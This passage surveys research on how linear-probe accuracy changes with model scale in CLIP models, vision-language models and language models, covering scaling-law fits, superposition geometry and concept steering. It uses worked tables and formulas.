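Three sizes of DINOv3 were too few to establish how probe accuracy changes with scale. OpenCLIP, the open reproduction of CLIP, has a longer series of models. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained models with about 150 million to 1.37 billion parameters, counting both the image and text encoders. The training sets contained 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, and each model processed 3, 13 or 34 billion pairs in total, including repeats. A name such as ViT-B/32 gives the size of the image encoder (B, L, H or g, from smallest to largest) and the width of its patches in pixels.

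### Probe error on logarithmic axes

Cherti and colleagues computed the image embedding φ(x) of every picture once, then trained only a matrix W to maximise the probability that softmax(Wᵀφ(x)) gives the right class. They trained probes on 10 pictures per class, 25 per class or the full training set, and for each model and dataset they kept the best of several learning rates and training lengths. The datasets were ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and VTAB (19 tasks ranging from recognising pets to estimating distances).

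Among models trained on the same kind of data, plotting probe error against training compute on log-log axes gave a nearly straight line for all three. The table gives a rough idea of the slopes. It shows the error in per cent, based on published accuracies, for three models that each processed 34 billion pairs from the 2-billion-pair dataset. "Zero-shot" means classifying pictures by comparing them with captions, without any labelled pictures. The last row is the factor by which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error, calculated from the smallest and largest models.

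| Model | Compute per pair (B/32 = 1) | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet probe, 10 per class | ImageNet probe, full | CIFAR-100 probe, full | VTAB probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 33.5 | 37.6 | 23.1 | 14.0 | 28.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 11.9 | 24.8 | 26.1 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 25.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | 25.8 | 22.0 | 24.2 | 15.2 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| Factor per tenfold compute | – | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

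Zero-shot error and full-data probe error on ImageNet both fell by 34 per cent from the smallest model to the largest. Performance on VTAB improved much more slowly. The VTAB average combines object recognition with tasks about position, orientation and distance, so rapid improvement on ImageNet is a poor guide to improvement on other kinds of concept.

### How much compute it takes to halve the error

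For zero-shot ImageNet error, Cherti and colleagues fitted a power law to the best OpenCLIP model at each level of compute:

E = β · C^(−0.11).

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the error by 10^(−0.11), or about 0.78. Halving the error requires 2^(1/0.11), or about 545, times as much compute.

These figures are sensitive to the exponent. OpenAI's original CLIP models had a zero-shot exponent of −0.16, at which ten times the compute would multiply the error by 0.69, and halving the error would take only about 76 times the compute. The zero-shot errors of the three models in the table have a slope of about −0.13, at which halving takes roughly 210 times the compute. An exponent is therefore useful for predicting the error of the next model in a series, but predictions for a model that needs hundreds of times more compute can be badly wrong.

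### What "larger" means

The compute C is the work per pair times the number of pairs processed, so −0.11 is an exponent for total compute, not model size. A larger model needs enough data and training to benefit from its size. The next table gives the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of two of the models.

| Model | Pairs processed | 80 million distinct pairs | 400 million | 2 billion |
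|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 3 billion | 51.9 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 13 billion | 56.5 | 63.2 | 62.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 34 billion | 56.4 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 3 billion | 61.1 | 69.3 | 68.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | 64.0 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 34 billion | 64.8 | 73.9 | 75.2 |

Increasing the dataset from 400 million to 2 billion pairs made no clear difference until the models had processed 34 billion pairs, counting repeats. With 80 million distinct pairs, processing 13 billion instead of 3 billion still helped, but continuing to 34 billion, or about 425 passes through the dataset, added almost nothing. The L/14 trained on 80 million pairs did worse than the best B/32 despite having almost three times as many parameters, so comparing only those two models would make size look harmful.

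ViT-g/14 has more parameters than ViT-H/14, but its ImageNet linear probe was slightly less accurate (84.1 per cent against 84.9), presumably because it had processed 13 billion image-text pairs instead of 34 billion. The source of the data matters as well. OpenAI's L/14 and the OpenCLIP L/14 trained on 400 million LAION pairs have the same architecture and processed the same number of pairs, but OpenAI's model scored higher on ImageNet (84.4 per cent against 81.8), while the OpenCLIP model scored 0.8 points higher on CIFAR-100.

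Even when the data and training length are fixed, CLIP models of different sizes can differ in parameter count, patch size and embedding width. With 400 million training pairs, ImageNet probe accuracy rose from 74.9 per cent for B/32 to 78.7 for B/16 and 81.8 for L/14. More than half of that gain came between B/32 and B/16, which have the same number of parameters, but B/16 cuts the image into smaller patches and uses nearly three times the compute. The shared embedding also widens, from 512 dimensions in the B models to 1,024 in H/14, and in the DINOv3 study wider encoders gave better probes even when they were untrained. Probing an untrained copy of each OpenCLIP model would show how much of the trend comes from width.

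### Easier to separate, but not one direction per class

A falling probe error means that flat boundaries separate the classes better, not that each class has its own direction. The 512-dimensional embedding of B/32 has at most 512 independent directions, yet a probe on it sorts pictures into 1,000 classes with 77 per cent accuracy. The class directions might overlap, as in superposition, or the classes might be combinations of fewer shared features. To illustrate the second case, suppose four classes lie at (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1). A probe with these four vectors as its weights classifies every point correctly, but the embedding contains only two features.

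Adding the same vector u to the weights of every class changes every score by u · φ(x) and leaves the softmax probabilities the same. The data therefore determine only differences between rows of W, such as w_dog − w_cat, which mark the boundary between two classes, and not a direction for "dog" on its own.

Probe error can also fall simply because larger models hold more information. Fine-tuning gives a partial check because it trains the whole encoder, not just a linear readout of the original embedding. Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on ImageNet and got an error of 17.4 per cent for B/32 and 12.4 per cent for H/14. Probe error was 5.7 points higher than fine-tuned error for B/32 but only 2.7 points higher for H/14, which suggests that a larger share of the bigger model's useful information is linearly readable. This evidence is indirect, since fine-tuning can create features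 that the original embedding lacked, and both methods may be approaching a limit set by ambiguous labels.

### Curves that level off

Cherti and colleagues had few models and fitted straight lines, which would eventually predict an error close to zero. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, used a far denser set of runs, with 15 architectures and 11 training lengths from 1.28 million to 3 billion pairs. Their curve has two more constants:

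error = A · (C + B)^(−α) + E₀.

B accounts for very small models, which still get some answers right by guessing, and E₀ is the error that remains however much compute is available. Suppose that E₀ is 10 per cent, the error above E₀ starts at 20 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 per cent of that excess. The total error then falls from 30 per cent to 24, 19.8 and 16.9 per cent. The first step multiplies the error by 0.80 and the third by only 0.85, so the line on the log-log plot bends. No amount of compute could halve the 16.9 per cent error, because the result would be below E₀.

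Nezhurina and colleagues compared CLIP with MaMMUT, which learns to write captions as well as match them to images. CLIP was better at small scales, but MaMMUT overtook it somewhere between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) on all three training datasets. Either method could therefore have come out ahead in a comparison at a single scale.

They also tested how well the curves extrapolate. For a CLIP L/14 that processes 12.8 billion pairs in training, the curve predicted a zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 79.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 78.8 to 80.4. An existing model matching that description had reached 79.2. For MaMMUT, the curve predicted 82.0 per cent, with an interval from 81.5 to 82.6, but the model they trained reached only 80.3. Both models were trained on each pair about nine times, while the curves assume little or no repetition, which may explain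 why MaMMUT fell below its predicted range.

These laws cover zero-shot classification, retrieval and segmentation. They make it likely that the probe curves will bend too, but perhaps at a different point, because a probe depends only on the image encoder.

### Enlarging only the text encoder

The text encoders in the OpenCLIP series grew along with the image encoders. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) varied the two sizes separately in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*. They combined five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) with six text encoders (3 to 145 million) and trained each of the 30 combinations on two datasets, CC3M (about 3 million image-text pairs) and CC12M (about 11 million). The table shows the average zero-shot score over 30 tasks for an image encoder with 86 million parameters, trained on CC12M.

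| Text encoder, millions of parameters | 3 | 7 | 18 | 37 | 63 | 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot score | 31.6 | 36.2 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 37.7 | 37.9 |

The decline after 37 million parameters is small. When Char and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the 37-million-parameter encoder beat the largest one by an average of 0.8 points. The decline was larger with smaller image encoders and absent with the largest image encoder on CC12M.

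Across 31 datasets, linear-probe accuracy, unlike zero-shot accuracy, rose as the text encoder grew for the three largest image encoders and at worst levelled off for the others. Only the 3-million text encoder gave erratic results. The zero-shot and linear-probe averages cover different tasks, because Char and colleagues left out of the zero-shot average several tasks on which CLIP models only guess, such as locating an object. But the choice of tasks does not explain the contrast, which also appeared on ImageNet alone.

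Zero-shot classification and linear probing both apply a linear classifier to the image embedding φ(x). A zero-shot classifier gives class c the score t_c · φ(x), where t_c is the embedding of a caption such as "a photo of a dog". A probe gives it the score w_c · φ(x) + b_c, where w_c and b_c are learned from labelled pictures. If probe accuracy rises while zero-shot accuracy falls, good linear boundaries between the classes exist in the image embeddings, but the captions do not supply them. For example, suppose dog pictures lie at (0.8, 0.6) and cat pictures at (0.8, −0.6), so that the second coordinate separates them perfectly. If the caption embeddings are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0.6, 0.8) for "cat", the zero-shot classifier mislabels both, because a dog picture scores 0.8 for "dog" and 0.96 for "cat", while a cat picture scores 0.8 for "dog" and 0 for "cat".

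Char and colleagues measured two properties of the embeddings that fit this account. Alignment, the average squared distance between an image and its caption, got worse as the text encoder grew, while uniformity, which measures how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere, improved for images. A regression on these two measures explained 81 to 88 per cent of the variance in zero-shot scores on models left out of the fit. The modality gap mostly shrank as the text encoder grew, so it does not explain the decline. They suggest that better uniformity makes the image embeddings easier to separate linearly. This is plausible but does not follow from uniformity alone, because random vectors would also spread evenly without separating any classes.

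The cause seems to be overfitting in the text encoder, since a larger one always fitted the training pairs better. Doubling the weight decay on the text encoder alone raised the zero-shot score by 1.7 to 2.7 points in the four pairings that had declined, and it improved their alignment. The oversized text encoders were better at matching held-out CC12M pictures and captions, but they transferred worse to other datasets.

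This experiment is useful for probe studies mainly because the image encoder's architecture stays the same along each curve. The encoder's width and untrained version are identical at every point, so any gain in probe accuracy must come from what the encoder learned. On CC12M, enlarging the text encoder raised probe accuracy more than enlarging the image encoder did, except with the smallest image encoder. Part of the probe trend in the OpenCLIP series may therefore come from its growing text encoders, which the probes never use.

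The total number of parameters is a poor description of such a model. It predicted the zero-shot scores of left-out pairings with an R² of only 0.24. With N_v and N_t for the sizes of the image and text encoders, the formula

score = (β₀ + β₁ log N_v) · (1 − e^(−k N_t)) · exp(−c (log(N_v/N_t) − r)²)

reached 0.95. The first factor is a ceiling set by the image encoder, the second approaches 1 as the text encoder grows, and the third is a penalty for mismatched sizes. The penalty is smallest when the image encoder is about twice as large as the text encoder. That ratio probably depends on the data. Char and colleagues expect the best text encoder to become larger with more and cleaner captions, and their datasets are tiny next to the 2 billion pairs of OpenCLIP.

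### Better classifiers inside a generative VLM

In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026) tested whether a classification score can identify the best image encoder for a generative VLM. They placed different frozen encoders in the same LLaVA-style model and repeated the same training. In their most closely matched comparison, every encoder had been trained on ImageNet labels and supplied 196 visual vectors. For these encoders, ImageNet accuracy measures linear separability because the network's last layer is a linear classifier. Unlike a linear probe, however, this classifier was trained together with the encoder.

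The table shows three encoder families. MaxViT combines attention with convolutions, and VMamba replaces attention with scans across the image in four directions. "Questions" is the average score on questions about pictures, and "localization" is the average score for drawing a box around a described object.

| Encoder | Parameters, millions | ImageNet accuracy | Questions | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
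| ViT-S | 22 | 78.8 | 57.3 | 17.8 |
| ViT-B | 87 | 81.1 | 57.2 | 13.9 |
| MaxViT-T | 31 | 83.4 | 58.8 | 15.8 |
| MaxViT-L | 212 | 84.9 | 57.3 | 10.8 |
| VMamba-T | 30 | 82.6 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| VMamba-S | 50 | 83.6 | 62.4 | 39.2 |
| VMamba-B | 80 | 83.9 | 61.4 | 27.9 |

In all three families, the largest encoder had the highest ImageNet accuracy and the worst localization. But in a fourth family, MambaVision, localization improved from 21.0 with the smallest encoder to 31.2 with the largest. Linear probes on other classification datasets explained only part of the ranking, and some encoders that did well on the probes still made poor VLMs.

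Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla suspect that large encoders trained on class labels keep the information that identifies the main object but lose information about where things are. A standard probe would miss that loss. Their probe used either one summary vector or an average over the image, which can hide spatial information, as the driving study showed with bicycles.

The connection between the encoder and the language model also matters. With ViTDet-L, an encoder trained to detect objects, the VLM scored 13.1 on localization. Adding a third layer to the projector raised this to 44.6 with the same encoder. A probe on the encoder would have given the same result in both cases, so it could not have predicted the difference. The matched comparison did not include CLIP encoders. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the small differences in the "questions" column mean little, but the collapse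 in localization is much too large to attribute to variation between seeds.

### Scale and bias

The regular scaling curves for ImageNet also do not hold on tests where the background or another attribute misleads the model. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) evaluated 194 contrastive models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, all zero-shot. One test was hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the misleading attribute. The other was UrbanCars, whose composite pictures show a city or country car on a city or country background, next to a city or country object, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups. The paper measured accuracy in the worst group. The table gives the rank correlation of accuracy with model size and with the number of training pairs, where 1 would mean that a larger number always goes with higher accuracy.

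| | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83 and 85 per cent scored 86.4, 73.6 and 31.2 per cent on the worst group of UrbanCars. The last figure is well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Such correlations don't separate the effect of size from other differences between models, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image encoder varied. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, the larger model was 4.2 points worse on average, but it was better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. The average therefore reflects some large losses. Scaling does not reliably reduce this bias, but it would be wrong to conclude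 that it usually increases it.

Zero-shot tests cannot separate errors caused by the image embeddings from errors caused by the captions. Trager and colleagues narrowed CLIP's gap on CelebA by changing only the caption vectors, so in that case the image embeddings already encoded hair colour in a usable linear form. Probes trained on equal numbers of images from all eight UrbanCars groups could show whether the same is true of car type, and whether this changes with model size.

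Improvement also varies by concept. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that from OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 to its ViT-g/14, zero-shot accuracy rose from 43.4 to 59.0 per cent on counting and only from 11.5 to 12.7 per cent on negation, and fell from 30.6 to 28.4 per cent on spatial relations. Cherti and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy on the orientation of simple shapes was between 2 and 4 per cent at every size, when guessing among the 40 options would give 2.5 per cent.

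In generative VLMs, the effect of size on bias depends on the model family. *Melange* (2026), a benchmark of social stereotypes in artificial images, compares a model's fairness score on text with its score on pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL, the drop from text to pictures shrank from 0.345 at 3 billion parameters to 0.098 at 72 billion. InternVL3.5 showed no clear trend, and its 38-billion-parameter version had the largest drop of any model tested (0.525), despite the second-best text score in its family.

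## Probe error and model size in language models

The most explicit laws for probe error come from text-only language models. They are relevant to VLMs because every generative VLM contains a language model. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how probe error depends on model size and the number of labelled examples. They probed 20 base models (not further trained as assistants) from five families, using 32 to one million labels. Of their six tasks, judging whether a statement is true has the fullest results.

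### True and false statements

The statements come in pairs that differ only in the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps" is false. Wu and Wei generated more than a million statements from a public database of facts, using one template for each of 37 relations, such as birthplace or spouse. The false answer is always the true answer for someone else, so it does not look false on its own. The 36,000 test statements use relations absent from the training set, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising answers. One small flaw is that spelling reveals many of the answers about given names.

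The error is

E = 1 − AUROC,

so chance is again 0.5, and an error of 0.1 means that in one out of ten random pairs, the probe gives the true statement a higher score than the false one.

Wu and Wei used two kinds of probe. The first computes a linear score at each token (a word or part of a word) from every layer, then smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest, so the probe as a whole is not quite linear. The second is an ordinary linear probe on one layer at the last token of the prompt. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the first probe has 100,352 weights and the second has 3,584.

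### Error and size

With one million labels, the all-layer probe's error fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 in the largest (72 billion). The seven models lie close to a power law,

E(N) = A · N^(−α), with A = 0.15 and α = 0.22,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of N lowers the error by about 14 per cent, and halving the error takes a model about 25 times larger. No model is more than 0.012 from the line.

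The last-token linear probe follows the same law with different constants. In Qwen2.5, each doubling of model size lowers its error by 18 per cent. In the smallest model, its error is 0.08 higher than the all-layer probe's, but the two differ by less than 0.005 at 32 and 72 billion parameters. In the large models, a single vector therefore contains almost all the information about truth that the all-layer probe can extract. The last-token probe's steeper slope may partly reflect where a model gathers this information rather than how clearly it represents it.

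### Error and labels

With few labels, probes on every model are near chance. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards E(N), and it falls sooner in larger models. Wu and Wei describe this with one more constant, B = 3,400 for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N).

D is the number of labels, and E(N) is now the floor, the error that remains with unlimited labels. The next factor is the gap between chance error and the floor, and the fraction is the share of that gap that remains. Half of the gap remains when D = B/√N. The fraction depends on model size and the number of labels only through D√N, so a model four times larger needs half as many labels to close the same share of its gap.

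The table works this out for 1,000 labels.

| Model size | Floor | Share of the distance left | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 72 billion | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The predicted errors at 7 and 72 billion parameters differ by 0.14, but the error floors differ by only 0.04. Comparing the two models with 1,000 labels would therefore mostly measure how quickly a probe learns, and would greatly overstate the difference in what a well-trained probe can read.

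The fit is rough, with a typical deviation of 0.030 from the 70 measurements and a largest deviation of 0.115. For an error of 0.15, the law predicts a need for about 1,500 labels at 72 billion parameters and 8,000 at 7 billion. The measured numbers were about 790 and 16,000, so the larger model's advantage was greater than predicted.

The last-token probe learns more gradually, and Wu and Wei had to add an exponent g to the label term:

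B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g), with B = 304 and g = 0.61 for Qwen2.5.

With few labels, it does better than the all-layer probe, but the all-layer probe overtakes it at around 10,000 labels in the three largest models and around 30,000 in the four smaller ones.

### Five families, five slopes

The next table gives the constants for all five families. The two columns on doubling show the factor by which the error is multiplied when the number of parameters doubles. The constant B is for the all-layer probe.

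| Family | Sizes tested, billions | α, all-layer probe | Doubling, all-layer | Doubling, last-token | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5–72 (seven) | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 3,427 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8–9 (four) | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 404 |
| Gemma-4 | 2–31 (four) | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 1,252 |
| Ministral-3 | 3–14 (three) | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1,449 |
| OLMo-3 | 7 and 32 (two) | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 2,848 |

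If these slopes are accurate, halving the all-layer error requires a model five to six times larger in Qwen3.5 and nearly 800 times larger in Ministral-3. Some of the slopes are very uncertain, though. When Wu and Wei fitted only two neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes at a time, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. With four neighbouring sizes, which span a factor of about ten, the range narrowed to between 0.17 and 0.25. The Ministral-3 sizes span less than a factor of four. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, so it does not test the law, because a line can be drawn through any two points.

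Wu and Wei tested whether the laws can predict larger models by fitting them to at least three sizes of a family and predicting the next one up. Across all six tasks and both probes, the prediction at the largest number of labels was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 per cent of cases. A straight line through the errors of the two largest fitted models, plotted against the logarithm of size, was that close in 54 per cent. A tolerance of 0.02 is generous when the error itself is about 0.06, and neighbouring sizes often differ by little. On a relative measure, the law's prediction was within 25 per cent of the measured error in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent when assuming no change from the previous size. Predictions of whole learning curves were less accurate, with 47 per cent of the points within 0.02.

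On the truth task, results from the Qwen2.5 models up to 14 billion parameters were used to predict which probe would be better at 32 billion. The probes' predicted error curves crossed at 9,300 labels, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100.

Other properties may not improve so regularly. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) probes for six properties, including whether a model detects that it is being tested. The average accuracy of linear probes rose from 0.63 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.85 at 14 billion, and was nearly perfect from 30 billion upward. A Llama-4 model averaged only 0.74, with one property below chance. The paper describes the rise as a phase transition, but with only five models it is hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

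### More information in the same linear form

Wu and Wei also compared the last-token probe with a non-linear classifier, which helps separate a gain in information from a gain in linearity. In 13 base models, they replaced the linear readout with a small network with one hidden layer. With a million labels, the widest network lowered the AUROC by 0.001 on average, with a spread of about 0.01 between models.

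The non-linear probe recovered almost nothing that the linear probe had missed. The linear probe's error fell by about 0.2 from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, and the gap between the two probes was too small to explain much of that drop. Truth seems to be represented about as linearly in small models as in large ones, at least compared with what a small non-linear network can extract. The error probably falls because larger models have learned more facts. A model that never learned which service Darnell joined cannot represent the second statement as false, linearly or otherwise.

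Longer training also lowers probe error without any change in model size. In OLMo-3 7B, the last-token probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released base model. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, and none of their 59 models is untrained. The lack of an untrained model matters less here than for object positions in cartoon scenes, because random weights contain no facts about Darnell.

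### Overlap between directions

Geometry also gives a reason to expect wider models to be easier to probe. In the MIT study *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained versions of the toy network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. They controlled how many features the network stored in its d dimensions by changing the weight decay.

In weak superposition, the network stores only the most frequent features, and its loss (the reconstruction error) comes from those it leaves out. This loss follows a power law in the network's width d only if feature frequencies also follow a power law. In strong superposition, the network stores all features along overlapping directions. Its loss comes mainly from interference between features and falls roughly as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequency distributions.

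The 1/d is the average squared inner product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and so average 1/d. The squared inner product therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to width, while the typical size of the inner product shrinks as 1/√d. The width grows from 896 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 8,192 in the largest. For random directions, the squared inner product would fall by a factor of about nine and the typical inner product by a factor of about three, from 0.033 to 0.011.

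Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its output vector in the final layer as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/d. For the models' next-word loss they fitted

L = C / d^a + constant,

where the constant covers the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, including the unpredictability of the text. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from two published trends. The loss falls as N^(−0.35), and N grows as d^2.52, so the exponent in d is 0.35 × 2.52.

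Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, but this does not establish the cause. Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the processing in those layers must add to the loss, and they suppose that this part shrinks at a similar rate. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the measurements support one interpretation of the output vectors but do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Even in the toy network, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds the 1/d law only above a critical width. In narrower networks, some features get almost no representation, and the loss depends only weakly on width.

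### Whether overlap explains the probe results

Neither study shows that lower overlap makes probes more accurate, because Liu and colleagues did not measure probe error and Wu and Wei did not measure overlap. When Wu and Wei replaced √N in the label law with a power of the width, the fit was almost as good, and the best exponent was 0.93. In that fit, the number of labels a probe needs falls nearly in inverse proportion to width, which resembles the geometric account. But parameter count and width grow together, so the data can hardly separate their effects.

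Other results are harder to explain by overlap alone. The slopes differ about fourfold between families, although the geometry of random directions is the same in all of them. The probe error of OLMo-3 7B also more than halved during training, while the model's width stayed constant.

Interference that behaves like random noise would also produce a different curve. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one, plus normally distributed noise with variance proportional to 1/d. If the noise is set to match the last-token probe's error of about 0.26 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the predicted error at the largest model's width is about 0.03, but the measured error is about 0.06. At still greater widths, the predicted error would fall increasingly faster than a power law. Larger models may have more features active at once, which would slow the fall, but nobody has measured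 this for these probes. Overlap may well contribute, but missing knowledge explains more of these results.

### How many features a probe can read at a given width

A separate line of work asks how many features a linear probe could read, whatever training actually produces. The upper bound of Garg and colleagues was about k² log m dimensions for reading m features to within ε, when at most k are active at once with strengths up to 1. In the same February 2026 paper, they proved that the width must be at least of the order of

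(k² / log k) · log(m/k).

The proof of this lower limit considers the table of all products b_i · a_j, where b_i is the probe for feature i and a_j is the direction of feature j:

1. Accurate readings require diagonal entries close to 1. The table's rank, meaning the number of its independent rows, cannot exceed d.
2. A table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
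3. A theorem about graphs turns this into many interfering pairs, so many that at least one probe receives interference from 2k other features.
4. At least k of those 2k push the reading in the same direction. If exactly those k are active, the error exceeds ε.

Almost the same argument covers features that are simply present or absent, where the probe only has to classify correctly.

Step 4 relies on the worst possible combination of features. In Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, the probe has to work only with high probability for any given combination, and the feature directions are random. Positive and negative interference then partly cancel. The total from k features grows like √(k/d) instead of k/√d, so the required width grows in proportion to k instead of k². Without other noise, a sufficient width is

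d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure.

The table shows how many features can be active at once under each of the two sets of formulas, given a million possible features and an error of at most 0.5. That limit is just small enough to tell a feature at full strength from an absent one.

| Width | Every combination guaranteed | Given combination, 99 per cent probability |
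|---|---|---|
| 896 (smallest Qwen2.5) | 2 | 5 |
| 8,192 (largest Qwen2.5) | 6 | 53 |

These numbers are conservative guarantees, so those for a real model may be much higher. How they grow with width is more informative than the numbers themselves. Making a model nine times wider triples the number in the worst case and raises it about tenfold in the typical case. The typical case is closer to what an AUROC measures, because the AUROC averages over many inputs.

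Neither bound predicts the error of a probe on a trained model, because the directions a model learns are not random and nobody knows m or k for a real language model, let alone for one that processes images. The bounds are compatible with probe error falling as models widen, but they do not imply a power law or a particular slope.

### Image activations

Nobody appears to have tested the joint law for model size and number of labels on a VLM's image activations. The nearest results are for image encoders. In the OpenCLIP probes, error falls regularly with compute, but the tests cover only three label counts per dataset. Wu and Wei also cite an earlier law for ImageNet probes trained on ten labelled images per class, in which error levels off at a floor as compute increases. Their own fits for the truth task did not need a floor.

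The constants would almost certainly change in a VLM, because its language model has gone through further training. Even training as an assistant changes them. Laws fitted to the base Qwen2.5 models overestimated the last-token probe's error in the assistant versions by 0.084 on average, and did so in all 56 combinations of model size and label count.

The scaling law may also take a different form in VLMs. A language model can learn more facts as it grows, but it cannot recover image details that the encoder has discarded. If VLMs of several sizes use the same image encoder, the probe error for a detail such as a distant truck's blinker would probably level off at a value set by that encoder, however large the language model is.

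## Steering visual concepts in smaller and larger models

Steering models of several sizes can show whether the effect of a concept direction changes with scale. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) steered six generative VLMs in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The six include two sizes each of Qwen3-VL (8 and 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 and 27 billion). The earlier LLaVA-NeXT experiment covered only object classes in one model.

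### Vectors from 100 pairs of pictures

For each concept, Deng and colleagues collected 100 pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without:

- For entities, such as a cat or an apple, the second picture was the same photograph with the object edited out.
- For visual styles, they paired an original image with a version redrawn in one of 22 styles.
- For emotions, they paired pictures that evoke one of seven emotions with pictures that evoke contentment, which served as the neutral state.
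- For 20 abstract concepts, such as peace, they used photographs of the concept and of its opposite, such as war.

The pairs are less closely matched further down the list. Removing an apple changes little else in the picture, whereas photographs of peace and war differ in almost everything, so differences between the categories may partly reflect how closely the pairs are matched.

At each layer, they computed the difference of means from the activations at the last position of the prompt. They added each vector to the residual stream at its own layer, one layer at a time, with a strength of 1. In one example, the vector for "fish" made a model say that a glass on a table of fruit contained what might be a fish. As in the driving study, a vector from the last position of a late layer may encode the model's next words more than the content of the image.

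GPT-4o judged whether the new description contained the concept. The peak success rate is the share of successes at the best layer. The distribution uniformity index (DUI) measures how evenly success is spread over the layers. It is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If s_i is the success rate when steering at layer i, L is the number of layers and s̄ is the average rate, then

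G = Σ_i Σ_j |s_i − s_j| / (2L² s̄).

If steering works equally well at all L layers, the DUI is 1. If it works equally well at m layers and fails at the others, the DUI is m/L.

| Family and concept | Peak success, smaller | Peak success, larger | DUI, smaller | DUI, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, entities | 0.610 | 0.647 | 0.089 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-VL, styles | 0.291 | 0.562 | 0.164 | 0.157 |
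| Qwen3-VL, emotions | 0.556 | 0.673 | 0.525 | 0.272 |
| Qwen3-VL, abstract concepts | 0.174 | 0.160 | 0.299 | 0.411 |
| Gemma3, entities | 0.596 | 0.639 | 0.012 | 0.099 |
| Gemma3, styles | 0.154 | 0.200 | 0.523 | 0.443 |
| Gemma3, emotions | 0.900 | 0.873 | 0.306 | 0.314 |
| Gemma3, abstract concepts | 0.304 | 0.360 | 0.307 | 0.410 |

Peak success was higher in the larger model in six of the eight comparisons, which fits the claim that larger models are generally easier to steer. But five of the eight differences are smaller than 0.05, and with only seven emotions and 20 abstract concepts, such small differences may come from the choice of concepts. Steering was less successful for styles than for abstract concepts in four of the six models, although Deng and colleagues call abstract concepts the bottleneck.

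Their main claim about scale is that, as measured by the DUI, larger models spread abstract concepts over more of the network and confine the other three categories more tightly. The first half holds in both model families. The second holds in only four of six comparisons, and two of those four differences are below 0.01. The two exceptions are in Gemma3, where the DUI rose from 0.012 to 0.099 for entities and rose slightly for emotions.

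### What the spread over layers measures

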